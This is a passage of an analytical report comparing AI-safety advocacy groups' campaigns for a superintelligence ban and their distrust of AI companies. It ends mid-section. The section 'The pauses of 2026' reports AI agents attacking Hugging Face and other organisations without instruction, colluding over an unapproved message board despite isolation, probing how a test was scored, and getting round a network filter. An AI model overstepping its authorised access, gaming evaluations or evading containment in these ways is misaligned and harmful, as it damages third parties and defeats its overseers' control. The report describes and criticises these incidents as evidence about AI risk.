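The same note lists six conditions for success. ControlAI would have to maintain a good internal culture while growing very fast, its estimates of what advertising can achieve would have to be right, and it would have to keep raising money. Superintelligence would have to become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries. Governments would have to stay focused on extinction. The United States and China would have to join the ban, or the countries behind it would have to be strong enough to deter anyone who stayed out.

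If each condition were equally likely given the others, each would need a probability of about 68% for the overall chance to be 10%. That seems optimistic for making superintelligence a top-ten issue in several countries, and more so for winning over or deterring China. A donor who thought the chance was 1% might still donate if the alternative was extinction.

About $16 million of the $50 million would go to advertising. ControlAI cautiously estimates that this would buy enough views for every American adult to see its advertisements about three times. But it thinks a person must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. It would therefore do better to show the advertisements to a tenth of adults about 30 times each, though most Americans would then never see them.

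ControlAI expects that within a year this budget would give it 2 million supporters, up from 180,000 email subscribers. When it asks subscribers to contact their lawmakers, about 2% do so. If 2% of 2 million supporters each sent one message, Congress would receive 40,000 messages, an average of about 92 for each of the 435 House members, or roughly one for every 8,000 residents.

Ninety-two emails in a week might well get the attention of an office that had never received one about superintelligence, but they would not make a member who had won by 20,000 votes fear losing the next election. Miotti and colleagues also assume that the response rate would not fall tenfold as the list grew, which would leave each member with about nine emails.

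ControlAI plans to concentrate on a few states to get round this problem. If the 40,000 messages came from 50 districts, the representatives of those districts would get an average of 800 each. But representatives care mainly about their own voters, so ControlAI would have to find its new supporters in those districts, which is harder than finding them anywhere in the country.

The number of messages also exaggerates the number of voters behind them. About 30,000 people have sent ControlAI's 200,000 messages so far, nearly seven each on average. Da Rui and Fournes would see some value in the repeat messages because they show commitment. They follow Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who thought politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

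### Comparison with eight British campaigns

Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen to cover a range of methods, sizes and political circumstances. For each campaign, they collected the number of supporters, the time taken, the staff and its starting advantages. They conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient they found. The table compares it with three of the eight.

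| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Main method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Private briefings |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Public pressure and local referendums |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Mass letter-writing and a coalition |

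ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month, twice as many as Zero Hour, which lgonza considers probably the most comparable campaign. But ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The People's Pledge gained MPs much faster, with 87 in a year against ControlAI's 46 or so in sixteen months. The People's Pledge had rich, well-connected organisers, a friendly press and a public that already wanted a referendum, so ControlAI's result is respectable for a small group with an unfamiliar cause.

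The best evidence for PauseAI's approach is The Big Ask, a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Climate change was already a familiar issue, but the campaign was asking for something new, because no country had yet passed a binding national climate law. However, Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 other organisations, which is more than PauseAI or ControlAI can yet match.

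Greenpeace's Climate Vote project collected 223,737 pledges from voters in about a year, but its supporters sent only 10,315 emails to candidates. This suggests that broad public sympathy is hard to turn into pressure on particular politicians, and lgonza takes it as a reason to brief politicians directly.

Because all eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful, the comparison cannot show how often a campaign starts as well as ControlAI's and then achieves nothing. It also counts quite different acts as support. The 412 MPs in the Big Ask signed an early day motion, which commits an MP to very little, while some other campaigns asked MPs to back specific legislation.

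### Marches, advertisements and polls

PauseAI uses protests to show politicians that it has a constituency. In February 2026 about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes call it the largest AI safety protest to date, though it was tiny for a London march. Only a handful of people had attended PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. PauseAI probably gained more from the press coverage than from the turnout, since several international newspapers illustrated articles about public concern with photographs of placards demanding a pause.

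PauseAI organised the march with groups that campaign on the present-day harms of AI, so not all of the marchers had come to demand a pause. Da Rui and Fournes say that marchers who came because of those harms converged on the demand for a pause at a citizens' assembly afterwards.

PauseAI also has a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Its first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, involved twelve national groups and produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. In the long run, PauseAI is counting on a shock, such as a serious accident, to bring in far more people than it could recruit by itself. It wants trained organisers in place beforehand because it expects the opportunity to be brief. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the money would produce a large and effective movement within two years, but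 he does not estimate how likely that movement would be to win a pause.

FLI spends more on publicity than PauseAI has spent on everything since 2023. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million on the campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The announcement is about jobs, children and pride in human work, and calls for "common-sense" safety rules rather than a ban on superintelligence.

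These subjects may well reach people who would dismiss talk of extinction. But a legislator could respond by passing a law on children's chatbots and consider the matter settled, which is the kind of half-measure ControlAI worries about.

Polls have a similar problem. Hardin says that a large majority in each of the five states strongly supports regulating AI, but gives no percentages or question wording. The wording matters because a voter could easily say yes to "Should the government regulate AI?", hesitate over "Should the government ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe?", and say no to "Would you accept a weaker economy to prevent superintelligence?". Only the last of these invented questions resembles the choice a government would face.

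Telling a pollster that you are worried about AI does not put pressure on politicians. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, recalled surveys in which about four fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects. But at the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's staff, an aide said that no constituent had ever raised AI.

### What reached the British parliament

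By March 2026 the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support (official record, Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI believes it was the first organisation to prompt a debate in a major country's parliament specifically on prohibiting superintelligence. A short debate of this kind ends with a minister's reply and no vote.

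In March, Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill, with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It would not have banned anything in advance, but ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents it as possibly the first chance to define superintelligence in law. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

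Sobel's private member's bill, which he introduced on 8 September 2026, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence, defined as any AI system that could seriously damage British security by subverting or getting round the human authorities responsible for it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but someone would still have to work out what a system could do before its makers had built it.

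A week after Sobel introduced the bill, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, and according to Figueiredo it was considering narrower measures on national security risks. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law.

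ControlAI can get backbenchers to act, but it has not yet persuaded ministers, who decide what Britain asks for in negotiations. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 recorded meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers at the time, so the count is not a fair measure of its effort. Miotti and colleagues now want to work more with the executive branch.

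Ministers may be holding out because too few voters care, as PauseAI would say. They could also think that a British ban would achieve little while American companies kept developing AI, or not believe that the danger is so great. More letters from constituents would not address either objection.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until that department had staff and safety rules, companies could not train or modify any system above 10^25 operations, the same limit that PauseAI proposed in 2024. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that people who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison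 for up to 20 years.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed the ban before they introduced it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The House bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, along with any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. A system only as good as a human at most things could have been illegal under the early wording, but it would not meet the first part of the House bill's definition.

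The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. It is therefore an attempt to turn public pressure into a negotiating position, although the president, not Congress, negotiates with other countries. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

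In November both versions were still in committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects in the next Congress should be better, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, as Landes noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But the party has not adopted the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

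ControlAI, which drafted the British bill, also advised on the American one, according to Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. It is hard to say how much ControlAI influenced legislators, because Mynet attributes much of their growing concern to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a large group of its AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to.

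The Lords debates and the March amendment came before the incident, so campaigning can have some effect without a crisis. Both bills to ban superintelligence came after it, which fits PauseAI's view that an organisation has to be ready when an opportunity comes, though it was mainly ControlAI that was ready.

### Are the signatures cheap?

The statement that British lawmakers sign for ControlAI says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention a ban. Labour had already promised such regulation in its election manifesto, as a signatory pointed out in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A Labour MP could therefore sign without opposing the party's policy or losing any votes.

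ControlAI replies that a signature is only the first thing it asks for. It also counts the speeches, articles and interviews in which lawmakers it has briefed mention extinction from AI or the need to prevent superintelligence. It had counted 21 in Britain when the campaign had about 110 supporters. Even if each came from a different supporter, fewer than a fifth of them had spoken or written publicly about these issues.

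Some went much further. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who signed ControlAI's statement, argued for an international prohibition in an article for RUSI, a defence think tank. The letter to Burnham is also a tougher test than the original statement, because it asked him to support a ban that his government opposed. More than 70 parliamentarians signed it, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed ControlAI's statement by May. The two lists may not overlap completely, but many lawmakers seem to have been willing to ask for more than the statement did. Even this letter carried little risk for a backbencher, though. Voting against the government would be a better test, but ControlAI has not yet had the chance to ask for that.

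### Is public support shallow?

American voters considered about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and approved about 33 that restricted them, according to Landes. The voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure, so a politician would be wrong to count their votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI does not count them that way, and it refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because they do not address the risk of extinction.

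A director of PauseAI Australia, in a reply to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join PauseAI are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. PauseAI Australia still keeps to extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. This is sensible, but a politician who hears from PauseAI about extinction may overestimate how many members would base their vote on it.

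Da Rui and Fournes reply that people often become committed through the people they know. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in that they had friends taking part and had organised before. PauseAI therefore trains organisers to train others, and hopes that a newcomer who joined because of her job will come to care about extinction by spending time with people who already do.

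The study supports PauseAI's recruitment methods more than it supports the group's hopes for its members' opinions. McAdam's applicants already agreed with the campaign they were joining, while half of the Australian recruits do not yet put extinction first. The number of deeply committed people also seems small. About 2,000 of ControlAI's 180,000 subscribers have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small campaign actions. PauseAI's strongest national group, in France, has just over a hundred paying members.

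### Do movements drift or polarise?

ControlAI sees the environmental movement as a warning. Miotti and colleagues think the movement took in so many allies with other causes that it ended up opposing things that would help the climate, such as nuclear power. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before deciding at the end of 2024 to work only on extinction. It would now count a lawmaker's speech about job losses as a failure. This should keep its staff focused on extinction, but the legislators they persuade could still support a weak law.

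PauseAI can revoke a national group's licence, and it has a central charter, a code of conduct and rules for dealing with the press. It also rules out violence and says it will refuse to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence. However, one of its 2026 campaigns starts with the threat to jobs and tries to lead people from there to concern about extinction, an approach that already counts as drift by ControlAI's standards.

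PauseAI's central organisation does not control everyone who uses the name. Critics who replied to da Rui and Fournes said the public will not distinguish PauseAI from PauseAI US. One of them accused the head of PauseAI US of personal attacks on people in AI safety. A colleague defended her telling people who join AI companies that the work is morally wrong.

Another commenter relayed a worry that companies or rival interests would take over a successful movement, or the regulator it had created, and use it to protect themselves. Private negotiations might be harder to take over because they involve fewer people. Da Rui and Fournes accept that a takeover could happen. To prevent it, they rely on a demand so clear that supporters would notice if anyone changed it, and on well-drafted policy from groups such as MIRI. A regulator is harder to protect, though, because a company can weaken it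 through technical rules that few supporters would read.

Polarisation is perhaps the more immediate danger in the United States. ControlAI expects its cause to stay nonpartisan because extinction would kill everyone regardless of party. The British amendment and the American bill on emergency shutdown both drew support across party lines. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says ControlAI has shown a draft ban to congressional offices in both parties.

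The ban that reached Congress came from two leading progressives, who said Democrats should make it a priority if they won the midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day before, President Trump had told the United Nations that he would "only encourage superintelligence", although he used the word to mean AI in general. If Republicans come to see the ban as a Democratic cause, some who might have supported it will probably no longer consider it.

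A group that depends on one party can lose much of its support when that party loses an election. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. Relying on one party would be a bigger problem for a treaty, because US ratification needs two thirds of the senators present, and Democrats do not have nearly that many.

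## How far the groups distrust AI companies

The groups don't trust the leading AI companies to stop before building anything dangerous, though their reasons vary. If the companies promised to stop and the groups believed them, much of the years-long work of winning over voters and legislators would be unnecessary.

People can distrust an AI company's motives, its incentives or its competence. They might think its leaders are dishonest, or think they are honest but worry that they profit from going ahead. They might also trust the company on both counts and still object because they think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. More honest leaders would remove doubts about motives, and a law that bound every company would ease doubts about incentives, but neither would help if nobody knows how to build it safely.

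### What each group says

MIRI mainly doubts AI companies' competence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that developers grow an AI system through training without understanding what happens inside it, so they cannot reliably choose what it will want. The "anyone" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore includes the most careful company. MIRI's long work on alignment gives it some authority to call the problem hard, but a small nonprofit's failure may be weak evidence of what a company with billions of dollars could do. MIRI also worries about incentives. Scher and colleagues describe developers as stuck in a race, but MIRI thinks a company freed from the race would still fail.

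ControlAI attacks the companies' motives most directly. Miotti and colleagues write that AI companies and their leaders "constantly soften their communications" and talk about other risks to avoid mentioning extinction. They cite Anthropic's head of growth, who said the company adjusts its messages to seem "less over the top". They also cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had meant the effect on jobs, Altman did not correct him and talked about employment.

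The example from Anthropic is fairly weak, because a head of growth's job is to make the company appealing. Altman's answer is harder to excuse. But in 2023 the heads of the top companies, including Altman, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, so they have hardly kept the danger secret.

By June 2026 ControlAI was accusing AI companies of deliberately sending mixed messages. Anthropic had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and OpenAI soon published something similar. ControlAI argued in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that such statements let worried employees and politicians hear concern while investors hear that progress will continue. It compared the companies to tobacco firms and pointed out that OpenAI asked Congress for regulation in 2023, warned against it in 2025, and in 2026 endorsed state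 legislation that included a bill largely shielding it from liability.

This pattern suggests that OpenAI adjusts its position to suit its audience. It is weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, since mixed messages could also come from disagreement among the company's leaders and staff.

PauseAI expresses all three kinds of distrust. Da Rui and Fournes say the labs either underestimate how hard alignment is or are reckless about it, and they think other leaders race only because they feel trapped.

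FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies face no regulation, which puts them in "a race to the bottom against each other". On this view, replacing every chief executive with a more cautious one would achieve little, because the new executives would face the same competition.

### Google and the missing safety report

PauseAI's most detailed complaint about a broken promise concerns Google DeepMind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

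The timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* begins on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any information about safety tests. The model was arguably the most capable in the world at the time. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said that the company had tested the model but regarded the release as "experimental". By then Google had made it available to hundreds of millions of free users. On 16 April Google published a short model card, which describes a model and its testing. On 28 April it added a longer document that mentioned outside testers without naming them.

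PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group asked Google only to keep the promises it had already made, though it said its ultimate goal remained a moratorium. Two months later PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. TIME reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed it by then, and the total has since reached 63, from Westminster and the devolved legislatures. The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to count any public release as deployment, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model.

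Google denied breaking its promises. A spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with several outside testers, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But the institute received it only after the public release.

PauseAI says Google broke the spirit of its promise to test first and explicitly broke its promise to be open about outside testing. The distinction seems fair. A breach of the first promise would be hard to prove, because Google says it ran its own tests before the release and had promised to consider outside results only "as appropriate". Its record on openness is worse. In April it declined to tell journalists whether the British government had tested the model, and it confirmed the testing only in August, when the letter was about to appear. The passage that PauseAI quotes sets no deadline for the explanation, but five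 months is a long delay when companies release new models every few months.

PauseAI worried that a company willing to cut corners when the stakes were low would do the same when they were high. Nobody in this dispute claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro itself could cause mass destruction. The evidence best fits distrust of Google's incentives, because Google had said it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

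Google's rivals had done much the same. According to TIME, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) added that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had focused on Google because the company's AI lab is in London. He concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation. Yet the letter seems to have led Google to name some of its testers, so public pressure can change a company's behaviour a little without a new law.

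### ControlAI's list of inconsistencies

In January 2025 ControlAI published *Artificial Guarantees*, a list that pairs things Anthropic and OpenAI have said with things they have done. It includes no replies from the companies, and some pairs are more convincing than others.

One of the better entries is Anthropic's supposed assurance that it would not advance the state of the art. ControlAI contrasts this with the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". If Anthropic made that promise, it plainly broke it. But people still argue about what it promised, because it seems to have given the assurance informally and many of its employees deny that the company broke it.

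Several other entries concern lobbying. ControlAI notes, for example, that Anthropic wanted governments to create testing and auditing regimes but lobbied against the testing and auditing that California proposed. This criticism is weaker than it appears, because a company can consistently support regulation and oppose a particular bill. In August 2024, Anthropic also told California's governor that the benefits of the amended bill, SB 1047, probably outweighed its costs. The criticism would be stronger against companies that support regulation in general but object to each actual proposal, though showing that pattern would take evidence from more than one state bill.

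The entries on Altman mostly show a change of tone. He once said that if AI development went badly, it could mean "lights out for all of us". Later he said human-level AI would change the world much less than people think. He may have changed his mind, or he may have adapted to investors who dislike talk of extinction. ControlAI assumes the latter, but the quotations alone are not enough to tell which is true.

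### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made one promise much more formally. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

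Some Anthropic employees apparently treated the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, later defended changes to the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance, unlike any vague promises about the state of the art. He said they had told him to hold the company to it.

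Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, but it promises to follow them in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

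Anthropic makes the same basic argument that the groups make for a treaty. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which a responsible developer that paused would let those with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

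Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. For instance, protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic also found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, and by the time a laboratory trial finishes, more powerful models are available. This made the old promise weaker than it looked, because Anthropic made the judgment itself and had a strong commercial reason not to reach a conclusion that might force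 it to stop. It says that in doubtful cases it added the safeguards anyway. MIRI's draft treaty largely avoids the difficulty by limiting the computing used in training, which inspectors can measure more easily than danger.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Stuart Russell, who helped grade the companies for FLI, goes further in a comment it published, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy contains no such plan, though the company has given up the clearest commitment that could have forced it to stop. It promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and submit some of those reports to outside reviewers.

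The groups largely share Anthropic's reasoning, so they can hardly call it dishonest. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a unilateral pause is not a long-term answer. Anthropic's timing is more awkward. It withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind, and it admits that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

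Anthropic's new policy probably makes its competitors think the company is less likely to stop, which would make them more likely to race in the two-company example. Its promise to act when others do is more useful because such promises from several companies could in theory produce a halt, but each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it made the commitments. A promise is supposed to bind people who later regret it, so his change of approach supports the groups' view that only law can hold AI companies to their commitments, even if he is right about the best policy for Anthropic.

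### FLI's grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) compares the companies more systematically in its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They judged the companies against absolute standards and could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. FLI averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

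| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The low grades for existential safety mostly reflect the panel's judgement of the companies' competence. The grades cover a company's strategy for preventing an existential catastrophe, its monitoring and control of its own systems, and its safety research. The panel called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". It also doubted two leading research methods, interpreting a model's internal workings and reading its written reasoning, because detecting a dangerous intention does not prevent it.

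FLI also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. It says reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how their companies compete and lobby. Tegmark talks mainly about incentives, but FLI's Index also gives reasons to doubt the companies' motives and competence.

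The Index relies mainly on what companies disclose, and FLI cannot check most of it, so it is hard for FLI to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. FLI also campaigns for a prohibition, which gives it an interest in low grades. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed FLI's own Statement on Superintelligence, which Russell signed. But FLI left the grading to the panel, and one indicator cannot explain why no company scored above a C+. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades, because the panel's idea of adequate safety may be much stricter than a typical regulator's.

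In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause. FLI objects that they would stop only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and that none of them offers to go first. But MIRI wants more or less the same conditions in a treaty, and PauseAI no longer asks any country to go first. The companies are easier to criticise for not saying what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

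### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026 two of the companies did stop some of their work without waiting for a treaty.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

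Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

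The best evidence against distrusting the companies' motives is that OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a major release during an expensive race, which would be odd for a company that cared only about winning. But the companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since agents that break into other people's computers bring lawsuits and anger regulators. They chose for themselves how long to stop and what to fix, and they planned to resume afterwards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, six days after its largest training run resumed.

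The pauses also suggest that companies can delay briefly despite competition. A company can pause for a few weeks and stay ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, which Scher and colleagues estimate is about six months behind, though its American rivals are closer. But the groups want a halt lasting years, which is much longer than that lead.

The incidents support the groups' doubts about the companies' competence. OpenAI strengthened its controls in August, but an agent got past one of them in September. These agents were far less capable than a superintelligence would be, and their makers wanted to contain them. A company could learn from such failures and get better at containment, but MIRI would reply that the first failure to contain a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

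Some people inside the companies say much the same. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who puts the risk above 10% within a decade and says that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said on joining OpenAI's board that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust. Their candour weakens ControlAI's complaint about secrecy but supports MIRI's complaint about competence.

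Company leaders have also asked for outside restraint. In July Hassabis proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September AI executives increasingly thought they could not safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

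ControlAI had responded to this kind of talk in June, before the agent incidents became public. It told readers to watch what companies did and not to treat vague statements as wins, and predicted that the companies' actions would change little. David Krueger, another member of FLI's panel, was more positive in July. He called the chief executives' gestures towards a coordinated pause "welcome", but said that they still weren't telling people how urgent the danger was.

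OpenAI's pauses were actions, so by ControlAI's own test they should count for something. But OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher, which ControlAI regards as the most direct path to superintelligence, so the pauses do not show that the company has changed direction. They also did not persuade the groups to rely on the companies. In September, after the first pause, FLI called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, and Alex Sobel introduced the ban that ControlAI had drafted.

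### If the companies were trustworthy

Even if every company now training leading models told the truth about the danger and kept its promises whatever the consequences, and everybody knew this, the companies would understand alignment no better than they do today. Governments would still want powerful AI, and new companies could still enter the field.

MIRI's plan would barely change if AI companies were honest. Honest companies that underestimated the danger would still go ahead, and MIRI thinks the result would kill everyone. If they came to agree with MIRI, they could all stop at once, which would allow more time for negotiations. But the treaty would still have to cover new companies and secret government projects. Most of its inspections exist because the United States and China do not trust each other, and honest companies would not change that. The treaty might need fewer interviews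 with company researchers and rely less on whistleblowers.

If AI companies' chief executives were trustworthy, ControlAI would have much less work to do. The executives would tell legislators about the risk of extinction themselves, probably with more authority than a campaigner, and ControlAI would no longer need lists of broken promises. It would still want an international prohibition backed by national laws, though a licensing system could rely more on what companies reported about themselves.

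PauseAI would no longer have a reason to campaign against Google to make it keep its word. The leaders it calls trapped would be ready to sign a treaty, and no existing company would have a reckless leader. Politicians would find it easier to act because the industry would no longer lobby against them. PauseAI might therefore manage with a smaller movement, but it would still need one wherever a government wanted superintelligence for itself.

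If AI companies were trustworthy, they would report their own failings, and FLI could retire much of its Index. Its Statement would still apply, because it requires both scientific agreement on safety and public support. Companies could help scientists agree by opening their research to outsiders, but good behaviour alone would not win public support.

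## What lobbying research says about groups that go public

Besides distrust, the groups may campaign in public because AI companies will not meet them, or because the companies listen but don't change what they do. Political scientists have spent decades testing a general version of this explanation on charities, trade associations and protest movements, and have found some support for it, but less than one might expect.

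### Outsiders and losers

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the classic argument that the losing side in a political conflict wants to bring in the public, which the winning side wants to avoid. He compared political conflict to a fight in front of a crowd. If bystanders can join in, the result depends less on the two people who started the fight than on who comes to help them. A company that gets what it wants in private meetings has no reason to publicise them, while its opponents may gain by calling a newspaper.

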